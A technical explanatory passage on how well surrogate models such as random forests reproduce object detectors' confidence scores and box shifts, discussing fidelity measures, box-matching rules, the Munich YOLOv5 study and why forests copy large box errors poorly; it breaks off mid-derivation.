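# Reliability of surrogate explanation models for object detectors

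## What a detector outputs and what a surrogate model is asked to copy

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, one around each object it finds. Every box has a class label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles use detectors to find road users in camera images, and detectors are also used in medical imaging, robotics and surveillance. Most current detectors are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it gave one pedestrian a score of 0.9 and missed another.

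One way to investigate a detector is to build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that reproduces the detector's outputs, and to study that model instead. The surrogate may be a weighted sum of a few terms or a collection of decision trees. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) lists simple surrogates among the usual forms of explanation, alongside heatmaps and text descriptions. It also notes that research on explaining detectors remains scarce compared with research on image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it copies the detector closely, and some parts of a detector's output are easier for a simple model to copy than others.

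### From image to detections

Given a street photograph in which one pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, a detector starts by producing a very large number of candidate boxes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a range of one thousand to one million for Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies and refines them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, skip the proposal step and predict classes and boxes across the whole image in one pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent YOLO model whose dense output holds 8,400 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The network lays three grids over the image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. These grids have 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells, and each cell supplies one candidate.

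A candidate is a row of numbers. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents it as the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains an object of any class) and one probability for each class. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by the class probability to get the confidence score the user sees. Some other detectors have no separate objectness score.

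Many candidates will lie on or near the pedestrian, and two filters reduce them to a short list. The first deletes every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv5 and YOLO26, sets this threshold to 0.25 by default. On its sample photograph of a bus, a threshold of 0.10 leaves seven boxes, 0.25 leaves five and 0.75 leaves four. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) uses a threshold of 0.30. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) tunes the threshold separately for six detectors, which gives values from 0.14 to 0.36. A pedestrian with a score of 0.28 would therefore count as found in some of these set-ups and as missed in others, with no change in the network.

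The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the most confident box remaining. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this filter. The default version of YOLO26 doesn't use it because its developers trained it to output one box per object, with at most 300 detections per image.

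Ideally, one detection remains for the photograph. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) represents a detection as a class, a confidence score and a box $(c_x, c_y, w, h)$, where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre, $w$ the width and $h$ the height. A surrogate has to reproduce these quantities.

### Overlap and box shift

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes $A$ and $B$ is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

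$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The IoU of two boxes is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. If the 40 by 100 box moves ten pixels to the right, the old and new positions share 3,000 of the 5,000 square pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.6. The same shift for a nearby pedestrian's box, 200 pixels wide and 500 tall, gives an IoU of about 0.9. Ponn and colleagues, following common practice, counted a road user as detected if a predicted box of the right class had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground-truth box drawn by a human annotator. A real object without such a match is a false negative, and a predicted box that matches no real object is a false positive.

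IoU does not show in what way two boxes disagree. If the 40-pixel box keeps its centre and shrinks to a width of 24 pixels, the IoU is again 0.6. Box shift keeps the two kinds of disagreement apart. For a reference box $(c_x^0, c_y^0, w^0, h^0)$, the centre shift is the distance

$$\Delta_c = \sqrt{(c_x - c_x^0)^2 + (c_y - c_y^0)^2}$$

and the size shift consists of the differences $w - w^0$ and $h - h^0$.

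A box's shift can be measured from the ground-truth box or from the detector's own box on the unaltered image. The shift from the ground-truth box is the detector's localisation error. A surrogate that predicts this error can help an engineer find the conditions in which the detector misplaces boxes, but measuring the error requires annotated images. The shift from the detector's own box needs no annotation. It measures influence, meaning how much the box depended on the pixels that changed. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for explaining detectors, measures movement, width and height this way. It changes some pixels, runs the detector again and compares the new box with the old one.

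The two can come apart completely. Suppose the detector places its box 12 pixels too far left because of a lamp post beside the pedestrian. When an analyst hides the lamp post, the box moves to the correct position. The shift against the ground truth is now zero, while the shift against the detector's own earlier box is 12 pixels. A surrogate fitted to one of these quantities gives no direct information about the other. (Technical documentation has yet another use of the word "offset". In Ultralytics' *YOLOv5 Architecture* it is the position of a box's centre relative to a grid cell, an internal step in computing the box.)

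### Local and global surrogates, and their inputs

A global surrogate describes how a detector behaves across a whole data set or a range of conditions, for example, how its confidence falls with distance. The analyst fits it to detections from many images. A local surrogate explains one detection in one image. To build it, the analyst makes many altered copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and fits a simple model to the results, usually giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The explanation may not hold for other images.

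Surrogates also differ in how they describe the input. Some use scene features such as distance, occlusion, lighting and the direction a person is facing. Ponn and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to 15 such features of road users in nuScenes, a collection of annotated drives through Boston and Singapore. The forest predicted whether a given detector would find each object. Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) used random forests in *Safety Assessment* to predict the confidence and box outputs of YOLOv5. Scene features are useful because test engineers already describe driving conditions in these terms. But somebody has to record every feature for every object, and the surrogate cannot represent a factor that nobody recorded. In a later case study, Kurzidem identified fog density as one such missing input.

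False positives are hard to handle with this approach because a falsely detected pedestrian has no recorded age, posture or degree of occlusion. For these cases, Kuznietsov and colleagues could use only the distance, size and orientation of the predicted box. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) replaces the detector with a small neural network during simulated driving. This surrogate takes as inputs the position, speed, size and occlusion of road users that are actually present in the scene, and by design it cannot produce a false positive.

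Other surrogates take as input which regions of the image are visible. The analyst divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that are hidden or shown together. LIME and KernelSHAP are the standard methods. The surrogate assigns each region a weight; for example, a pedestrian's legs might add 0.2 to the confidence score. This requires no annotation, but the weights apply only to the regions of that image.

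Global surrogates mostly use scene features and local ones mostly use image regions, though the pairing is not strict. Ponn and colleagues also used their forest, a global surrogate, to explain single cases by breaking down its prediction for individual pedestrians into contributions from each feature. This breakdown explains the forest's prediction, and how well it explains the detector depends on how closely the forest approximates the detector.

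### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is how often a detector's boxes and labels match the ground truth, while fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the detector's, whether or not the detector is right. If a detector misses every pedestrian in dark clothing and a surrogate predicts exactly those misses, the surrogate has perfect fidelity even though the detector is inaccurate.

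A good surrogate of the confidence score also copies the score's errors. A score of 0.9 should mean that about 90 of 100 such detections are correct, but Küppers and colleagues found that detectors' scores often depart from the observed rate, and that the gap widens towards the edges of the image. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) showed a related problem in networks that predict a single number. Linear surrogates could match such a network closely and still miss the gains that made it better than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

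An explanation is faithful if the inputs it marks as important are the ones the detector relies on. High fidelity does not guarantee this. For example, distant pedestrians are small in the image, so a forest that receives only distance may predict a camera detector's score quite well, even though the detector responds to pixels and has no measurement of distance. To limit this problem, Ponn and colleagues tested how well each of their original 22 features could be predicted from the other 21. They dropped seven but cautioned that the remaining features were still partly dependent on one another. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that a fitted forest may not reflect the true nature of the problem, and they checked its rankings against simpler statistics for each feature alone.

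### Measuring fidelity

For a yes-or-no output, such as detected or missed, fidelity can be the share of cases in which surrogate and detector agree. Confidence scores and box shifts are continuous and need a measure of distance. Let $f_j$ be the detector's output in case $j$, $g_j$ the surrogate's prediction of it, and $\bar f$ the mean of the detector's outputs over $n$ cases. The root-mean-square error is

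$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-g_j)^2}$$

and the coefficient of determination, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use as their measure of local fidelity, is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-g_j)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-\bar f)^2}$$

In both cases, the surrogate's target is the detector's output. When the shift is measured against the ground-truth box, calculating $f_j$ uses the annotation, but the surrogate still has to match the shift the detector produced.

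RMSE has the same units as the target, such as pixels for a box shift. $R^2$ has no units. It is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a surrogate that does only as well as always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. One measure can improve while the other worsens. For example, if the detector's scores on four altered images are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the surrogate predicts 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the RMSE is 0.12 and $R^2$ is 0.84. On another image the scores barely change, at 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.92, and each prediction is off by 0.05. The RMSE is now only 0.05, but $R^2$ is −4 because the errors are larger than the variation in the scores. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless one also knows how much the detector's output varied.

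Local surrogates can also be evaluated with weighted measures, in which altered copies count for more if they are close to the original. *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs* (2021), a study of networks that process three-dimensional scans, reports a weighted $R^2$ and weighted error measures.

### Why a detector is harder to copy than a classifier

A classifier with 80 classes returns 80 scores for every image, in the same order. To build a surrogate, the analyst picks a class and reads its score on each altered copy. A detector, however, may return one box for the original photograph, three for the first altered copy and none for the second, and the order of the boxes doesn't show which one is the pedestrian. Before fitting a surrogate, the analyst has to decide which box in each altered copy, if any, matches the original detection.

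Petsiuk and colleagues compare the original detection $t$ with every candidate $j$ on the altered image and take the one with the highest similarity,

$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \cos(P_t, P_j)\cdot O_j$$

where $L$ is the box, $P$ the list of class probabilities and $O$ the objectness score. Because the three factors multiply, a low value in any of them makes the whole similarity low. The rule nearly always yields a number, but that number mixes position, class and score.

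In the stricter of their two test settings, Padmanabhan and colleagues look only at the detector's final output and accept a match if the class is the same and the IoU exceeds 0.9. If there is no match, they treat the detection as gone and assign zero for the class probability and a large number of pixels for the movement of the box. This rule is severe for small objects. A 40-pixel-wide pedestrian's box can shift sideways by only about two pixels before its IoU with the original drops below 0.9, whereas a 200-pixel-wide box can shift about ten. Beyond that distance, the recorded shift jumps to the assigned value, and the surrogate has to fit this jump even though the matching rule created it. Their other setting avoids this by following the same output box inside the network, before any filtering, so there is always a box to measure.

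The detector's filters also cause jumps. If hiding one more patch lowers a detection's score from 0.26 to 0.24, the detection falls below the default threshold and disappears. If two candidate boxes for the pedestrian score 0.81 and 0.80, a slight change can reverse their order, and non-maximum suppression keeps the other box, which has different coordinates. A weighted sum of visible regions changes by a fixed amount for each region, so it cannot reproduce these jumps.

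Global surrogates have the same problem, but it is harder to notice. When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box from which to measure a shift in centre or size. Unless the analyst invents a value for these cases, a model of box shifts learns only from detected pedestrians, and its data excludes the worst failures.

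## Random forests that predict a YOLOv5 detector's outputs from scene features

*Safety Assessment: From Black-Box to White-Box*, which Iwo Kurzidem and colleagues presented at a software reliability workshop in autumn 2022, used random forests to predict YOLOv5's confidence scores and bounding boxes from scene features. The forests predicted the confidence score reliably only within certain constraints, and they predicted shifts in box centre and size reliably only when those shifts were small.

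Kurzidem and colleagues wanted a surrogate simple enough for people to follow, so that an engineer could trace any safety decision back to known factors. They chose the type of model and its inputs for this reason.

### How a random forest makes a prediction

A random forest consists of decision trees, and a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first question is whether a pedestrian is more than 30 metres away, and the second, for distant pedestrians, is whether something hides more than 40% of the body. A half-hidden pedestrian at 35 metres lands in the same group, or leaf, as the training pedestrians with the same two answers. If YOLOv5 gave those pedestrians scores of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, the tree predicts their mean, 0.50.

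The training algorithm finds the questions itself. At each step it tries out features and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the detector's outputs most alike within the two resulting groups, $A$ and $B$. For a numerical target, the usual criterion is to minimise

$$\sum_{j \in A}(f_j-\bar f_A)^2+\sum_{j \in B}(f_j-\bar f_B)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the detector's output for object $j$ and $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the group means. Take four pedestrians at 10, 20, 40 and 50 metres with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. A split at 30 metres leaves a sum of 0.01 and a split at 15 metres leaves 0.14, so the algorithm prefers 30 metres. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are small or another split would gain too little.

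A single tree is easy to read but unstable, because a few different training examples can change the first split and everything below it. A forest averages many trees. As Li, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Performance of Object Detection Models in Electron Microscopy Using Random Forests*, describe the method, each tree trains on its own bootstrapped sample. This is a random draw from the training data with replacement, so some objects appear twice and others not at all. Most versions also allow each split to use only a random subset of the features, which stops all the trees from starting with the same question. The prediction of a forest of $T$ trees for an object with features $x$ is the mean

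$$g(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x)$$

If three trees predict 0.50, 0.41 and 0.56 for the half-hidden pedestrian, the forest predicts 0.49.

Ponn and colleagues trained three kinds of tree model to predict which road users RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, would find. A single decision tree was right in 77.3% of cases, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, was right in 82.8%. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, reached 81.4%.

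### Features, targets and matching

The inputs in the Munich study are features of the open context, the safety engineering term for the unrestricted surroundings in which a road vehicle has to operate. Kurzidem and colleagues chose the features for their relevance to safety. A forest might copy YOLOv5 better if it took pixel values or the detector's internal activations as inputs, but an engineer could not act on a split based on one pixel's brightness.

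The forests predict the detector's confidence score, the shift of the box centre and the shift of the box size. The paper calls the confidence score the softmax score, after a function that many classifiers use to turn raw outputs into probabilities. The abstract does not specify which box the shifts are measured from, but the design suggests the ground-truth box. The inputs describe a real object in a scene, and the method involves no altered copy of the image that could supply a second detection for comparison. If the shifts are measured from the ground truth, the box forests predict localisation error rather than the influence of particular pixels.

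Training such a forest requires a table in which each row pairs one object's features with the detector's output for that object. A row might record a pedestrian at 32 metres, 40% occluded, in rain, with a score of 0.71, a centre shift of 4 pixels and a width 3 pixels too small. Building the table therefore requires matching detections to objects. *Simulative Uncertainty Analysis of Camera-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a master's thesis listed by Fraunhofer, describes the same kind of table, which matches object and scene features with YOLO's predictions, and calls it an introspection data set.

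The matching rule also limits which box shifts the forest can learn from. Ponn and colleagues required an IoU of at least 0.5 and the right class, so a box of the correct size can be shifted sideways by at most a third of its width and still match. That is about 13 pixels for a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 67 pixels for one 200 pixels wide. Kuznietsov and colleagues, who worked with three-dimensional boxes, instead required the predicted centre to lie within two metres of the true one, seen from above. Even for the same detector, the two rules would give a forest different ranges of errors to train on.

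### How closely the forests copied YOLOv5

The abstract describes the results in words, without error figures. The forest's prediction is a reasonable substitute for YOLOv5's confidence score under some conditions but not others. The forest predicts errors in the box's centre and size well when they are small, but not when they are large.

This second limit is hard to apply in practice because it depends on the actual shift. Engineers need annotated images to measure that shift and check whether the forest was within its reliable range. If they have only the forest and it predicts a shift of three pixels, the true shift may be three pixels, or it may be thirty in a case the forest failed to copy. Large box errors are also the most likely to matter on the road, for instance when a box shows a pedestrian in the lane as being on the pavement.

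The master's thesis is more favourable. It calls the errors of its random forests sufficiently low and concludes that the forests accurately reproduce YOLO's detection behaviour. The two works may not have used the same data, so they do not directly contradict each other. They could both be right even on the same data, since the average error can be low when a few boxes are badly misplaced.

In the thesis, the forests replace the detector in a simulation. One component models the surroundings and the camera, and the forests then predict the detector's response. The analysis samples many combinations of input values, runs them through both parts, and records how much the results vary and which inputs cause the variation. The detector's certainty about an object's existence, location and size depended heavily on distance. The camera measurement was most sensitive to random image noise. These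 results describe the simulation and apply to YOLOv5 only as far as the forests reproduce its behavior. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* similarly warns that a driving system may perform differently when its neural surrogate replaces the real detector.

The earlier work of Ponn and colleagues is the best documented source of numbers. They predicted only a yes or no for each object, which is a simpler target, but they published the whole procedure. They took 850 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from the nuScenes collection and used about 60% of them to adapt three detectors (SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) to the data. They then ran the detectors on the 300 test scenes, which held 36,000 images and about 126,000 road users within 50 metres of the car. For each detector, they trained one forest on about 90,000 of these road users and tested it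 on the remaining 36,000.

The forests correctly predicted whether an object was detected or missed for 84.8% of objects with SSD, 82.6% with RetinaNet and 81.4% with Faster R-CNN. The SSD forest improves on a constant guess by far the most. SSD found only 47% of the objects, so always guessing "missed" would be right 53% of the time, and the forest adds about 32 percentage points. RetinaNet found 69%, so always guessing "detected" would be right 69% of the time, and the forest adds about 14 points.

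The RetinaNet forest was also less accurate for objects that RetinaNet missed. It correctly predicted 87.1% of the detections but only 72.6% of the misses. RetinaNet missed 11,111 objects in the test data, and the forest wrongly predicted a detection for 3,046 of them. Someone who used this forest to find dangerous conditions would overlook more than a quarter of the detector's failures.

Ponn and colleagues also compared the forest's output, a number between 0 and 1, with RetinaNet's confidence scores. The forest was trained only on the labels "detected" and "missed", but among correctly detected objects its output still tended to rise with RetinaNet's score. Its outputs clustered near 0 and 1, so they matched the ranking of the scores better than their values. This is consistent with the Munich finding that a forest trained on scene features captures only part of the confidence score.

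The test data may not have been independent of the training data. Ponn and colleagues assigned 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing, using about one image per second from each camera. If they split the images at random, the same pedestrian could appear in the training data and, a second later, in the test data with almost the same features. A forest can score well on such a test partly because the test images closely resemble its training images. In their work on microscope images, Li and colleagues addressed this problem by running one evaluation with random splits and another that held out whole groups of images from a different source or imaging mode. For road scenes, the equivalent would be to hold out complete drives or a whole city.

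Simulation makes it easier to get enough data. Gerber (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to generate about two million data points for a pedestrian detector based on YOLOv3, with inputs such as weather and distance. Gerber used separate sets of this data to train tree models, calibrate their estimates and evaluate them. The models estimated the probability that the detector's output was correct. They were judged mainly by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between that probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1). Random forests were the most promising on this score, but they were harder to interpret than single decision trees.

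### From a forest to an explanation

One of two common ways to explain a fitted forest is to rank the features over the whole data set. A simple version measures each feature's importance as its share of the total reduction in squared error across all splits. If splits on distance account for half of that reduction, distance gets an importance of 0.5. The ranking shows which features the forest relies on in general, but not whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted score.

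The second follows one object down a tree. For the half-hidden pedestrian, the path is "more than 30 metres away, more than 40% hidden, predicted score 0.50", and an engineer can check each step. A forest of 100 trees has 100 such paths for each object, with different questions and thresholds, and its prediction is the average of their predicted scores.

For this reason, the label "white box" is disputable. Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025) class random forests as black boxes, like neural networks, and reserve "white box" for models such as single decision trees. A forest over a dozen named features is certainly easier to examine than YOLOv5, but nobody can read it in full. Forests that predict several numbers at once, such as a score and two shifts, are even harder to interpret, as Bardos, Mylonas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Interpretability of Random Forests for Multi-Target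 Regression*. They extract rules that explain a single case. Gnasso (2024) instead condenses a whole regression forest into one tree that describes its behaviour across the data set. Here that tree would be a surrogate of a surrogate, so an engineer who used it would have to check its fidelity to the forest as well as the forest's fidelity to the detector.

Ponn and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. The Shapley value of feature $k$ is

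$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(M(S\cup\{k\})-M(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $M(S)$ is the model's prediction when it knows only the features in $S$. In words, it is the average change that the feature makes when the features become known one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose a forest predicts a 0.63 chance of detection when it knows nothing, 0.75 when it knows that the object is a car, 0.60 when it knows only that the distance is 30 metres, and 0.70 when it knows both. Being a car adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.11. The value for distance works out at −0.04, and the two together account for the step from 0.63 to 0.70.

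With 15 features there are 32,768 subsets to consider, too many to evaluate for every object when the forest is large. Ponn and colleagues therefore used TreeExplainer, which uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values much faster. They applied it to a pedestrian that RetinaNet had detected. The forest's average output was 0.6293, and its output for this pedestrian was 0.600. The pedestrian's short distance and full visibility within the image border raised the output, while the small box and the category "pedestrian" lowered it. The below-average output indicates a slightly harder case than average, but the forest still correctly predicted that RetinaNet would detect the pedestrian.

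By Shapley values averaged over 1,000 objects, occlusion and object category had the largest influence and rain had the smallest. Ponn and colleagues also grouped the objects by one feature at a time and calculated the share detected in each group, without using the forest. By this measure, box size mattered most: detection rates ranged from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for larger ones. The rankings differ because grouping by box size also captures the effects of features that tend to go with it, such as distance, whereas Shapley values divide the credit among the related features.

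In a follow-up with a new case study, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *AI for Safety*, used other tools, examining the trees directly along with the distribution of the data and the correlations between inputs. Their random forest used boosting and predicted several outputs together. They examined clusters of similar cases within the forest to determine whether a problem came from a missing input feature, a gap in the data or a weakness in the model. For example, if a leaf holds 50 pedestrians with nearly identical features but YOLOv5's scores for them range from 0.2 to 0.9, the features in the table cannot account for the difference. If more data and a better model do not help either, a missing feature is the likely explanation. By this process of elimination, they used the cases where the forest failed to copy the detector to identify fog density as a feature missing from their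 data set.

### What scene features leave out

The forests in the Munich study copied one detector, so their explanations may not apply to others. Evidence from other work is mixed. Ponn and colleagues found the same trends in all three of their camera detectors. For example, each did about 20 percentage points worse on objects at their least favourable angle to the camera than at their most favourable. Kuznietsov and colleagues compared three camera detectors with three that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Whether the camera detectors missed a pedestrian depended mostly on distance, apparent size and occlusion. Two of the lidar detectors depended more on occlusion, speed and posture, and lidar detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians who stood or sat still. The third lidar detector, PointPillars, differed from both groups. An explanation of YOLOv5 is therefore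 a reasonable first guess about another camera detector, but a poor guess about a lidar detector.

Data sets also leave out some conditions, and a forest cannot learn the effect of something that hardly varies. The low rank of rain in the work of Ponn and colleagues may reflect nuScenes more than detectors. In the part of nuScenes that Kuznietsov and colleagues used, rainfall never exceeded 3.4 millimetres an hour, while heavy rain starts at about 6. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, so there was no fog. The coldest recording was at 21.7 °C. This part contains about 6,000 annotated moments, but they come from only 150 short scenes, and the recorded weather is constant within each scene. A forest trained on these data could rank weather as unimportant, which would mislead a manufacturer that relied on it in a northern winter.

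Correlated features, such as a pedestrian's distance and the size of their box, are another difficulty. If two features carry the same information, a tree can split on either, so the way importance is divided between them is largely due to chance. Ponn and colleagues dropped "night", one of seven features they removed, because the time of day already implied it. But they kept any dependent feature whose removal lowered the forest's accuracy by more than five percentage points.

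For the PointPillars detector, Kuznietsov and colleagues first measured how strongly each feature on its own was related to missed pedestrians, and found that posture, speed and occlusion were important. In the random forest for the same detector, these features mattered little. The length of the pedestrian's three-dimensional box had the most influence, and wind direction had a moderate influence. This may be because the features work differently in combination. But Kuznietsov and colleagues also point to the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict equally well while relying on different features, so another forest with the same accuracy could have produced a different ranking.

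For the same reason, none of these rankings establishes a cause. Suppose a forest predicts that YOLOv5 will give low scores to pedestrians in one district. The reason might be the street lighting there, the clothing people wear or the angle of the roads. To find out, an engineer would have to change one of these while holding the others fixed, which is possible in a simulator but rarely in recorded traffic. The method also cannot account for causes that the scene features do not record. Ponn and colleagues note that an attacker can change a few pixels so that a detector misses an object while the scene looks the same to a person. The scene features keep their values, so the forest's prediction does not change.

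### Predictors that use the detector's own output

Some more recent work uses the detector's output as the forest's input, so it doesn't need scene annotations. Li and colleagues trained a forest to estimate how well Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, finds tiny cavities in microscope images of irradiated metal. They started with 18 features, such as the number of detections, their average size and the distribution of their confidence scores, and kept the eight most influential. The target was each image's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections in one number between 0 and 1. On test data the forest reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 with a mean absolute error of 0.09. Once trained, it works on unannotated images, which a forest over occlusion or posture usually cannot do. A user can use it to flag images where the detector is probably doing badly, but not to identify fog or distance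 as the cause.

The fit can be much closer when the inputs and the target both come from the detector's output. *YOLO with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and vision-language foundation models for interpretable object detection* (2026) describes a surrogate with seven inputs, all taken from the detection, including the position of the box. The surrogate is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of the single weight an ordinary neural network learns, and people can plot and inspect these curves. Over 9,098 detections, it achieved an $R^2$ of 0.996 and a mean absolute error of 0.011. The study also reports the fit for different ranges of each input. Across five bands of horizontal position, for example, $R^2$ stayed between 0.995 and 0.996.

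These figures are far better than anything a forest over scene features has achieved, but the task is easier. The same network produces the inputs and the target together, after processing the image, and they share much of the same information. A forest over scene features has to predict the same output from distance, occlusion and weather, without seeing the image. The breakdown by range would be just as valuable for such a forest, because a single figure for all box shifts would hide the limit that Kurzidem and colleagues found.

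## Why a surrogate's fidelity depends on how far the box has shifted

Kurzidem and colleagues found that random forests trained on scene features copy small shifts in YOLOv5's boxes better than large ones. This is partly because a forest averages past cases and partly because a detector's boxes sometimes jump. The way analysts match boxes and measure the fit can also make the pattern look stronger or weaker than it is. Some of these effects follow from arithmetic alone. Researchers have measured others, though mostly on data unrelated to boxes.

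### Rare shifts and averaged predictions

Detector training penalises misplaced boxes, so large shifts from the ground-truth box should be rare, and forests predict rare values poorly. Suppose a leaf holds five pedestrians whose box centres are off by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 pixels. The leaf predicts the mean, 8 pixels, for every new pedestrian assigned to it. That is 20 pixels too low for a pedestrian like the fifth and 4 to 6 pixels too high for pedestrians like the others.

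The training algorithm could isolate the fifth pedestrian only if a feature set this case apart and the settings allowed very small leaves. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (Malhotra and Karanicolas, 2020) reports that the standard random forest package for R, by default, rejects any split that would leave fewer than five cases in a group. Resampling further reduces the influence of rare cases, because each tree trains on a random draw with replacement that leaves out about 37% of the training data. More than a third of the trees therefore train without any given large shift.

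Averaging also sets a hard limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of the targets $f_j$ in its training data:

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j(x)\,f_j,\qquad \alpha_j(x)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j(x)=1$$

If the largest box error in the training data is 30 pixels, the forest cannot predict a larger one, however thick the fog. This limit follows from how forests make predictions, and it causes problems in practice. In the paper's own application, forecasting corn yields, some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data.

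Within the limit, a forest's predictions also crowd towards the middle. Malhotra and Karanicolas measured this on seven public data sets, none of them about images. In one, the noise from aircraft wing sections ranged from 104 to 140 decibels, but the forest predicted only values between 110 and 132. The effect was barely visible in two of the other sets. It also appeared in artificial data whose features fully determined the target, so random noise cannot be the whole cause. When Malhotra and Karanicolas simplified the forest step by step, the effect persisted with random splits and no resampling. It disappeared only when every leaf held a single case, and then only on the training data. They concluded that averaging within leaves causes the effect and that more trees will not help, because every tree is biased in the same way. By their reasoning, the effect is stronger when a leaf is formed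 without using a relevant feature, because the leaf then mixes cases with all values of that feature. A forest that predicts box shifts without fog density as a feature would have this problem in every leaf.

Analysts can undo some of the pull, although none of the tests described here used box shifts. Malhotra and Karanicolas fitted a curve that stretches the predictions, which lowered the mean squared error on the wing data by 41%, from 14.2 to 8.4. *Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods* (2015) used a different correction and got a 42% reduction on the same data. Across its 12 data sets, however, the gain was usually only 2% to 10%, and the correction tended to help most where the features already predicted the target well. Boosting, which Kurzidem and colleagues added in their follow-up study, showed no such pull in the artificial data.

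An estimator can pull low values up towards the average and still have an average error close to zero. In simulations for *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026), a forest-based estimator did this when the estimation was hard, but small underestimates across the many ordinary cases offset the overestimates in the mean.

### Jumps between candidate boxes

The 28-pixel shift in the example may have a different cause from the other four. Perhaps the detector's usual candidate box was slightly off for four pedestrians, while for the fifth, non-maximum suppression kept another candidate that also covered a bicycle. If so, the shifts cluster around two values with none in between, and a prediction of 8 pixels matches neither cluster. The surrogate puts both kinds of case in the same leaf because scene features do not include the few pixels that can determine which candidate is kept.

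Detectors react abruptly to tiny changes. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) shifted images from COCO, a standard detection benchmark, by at most one pixel. For each image, they searched for the shifts that most raised and most lowered average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that accounts for missed objects and false detections, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The gap between the best-case and worst-case scores was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's gap reached 21.5 points on a sample of 100 images. In one photograph, a one-pixel shift changed an animal's label between elephant and cow.

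These gaps are between the best and worst choices for every image, so a typical one-pixel move has a smaller effect. Average precision also depends on lost detections and changed scores, and it does not measure how far any box moved. Non-maximum suppression cannot be the only cause, because CenterNet, the most sensitive of the three detectors, replaces it with a simpler step that picks out local peaks. Blurring the signal before downsampling cut the variation by about 30% in the other two detectors. The experiment supports the existence of jumps, but the claim that they account for the badly predicted large shifts is still an inference.

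### How matching removes large shifts

The matching rule of Ponn and colleagues excludes sideways shifts of more than a third of the box's width, and this cut-off follows from simple geometry. Take two boxes of width $w$ and height $h$, one displaced sideways by $d$. They share an area of $(w-d)h$ and together cover $(w+d)h$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

Le Jeune and Mokraoui (2023), in *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime*, use the same formula for square boxes. Requiring an IoU of at least $t$ and solving for $d$ gives

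$$d\le\frac{1-t}{1+t}\,w$$

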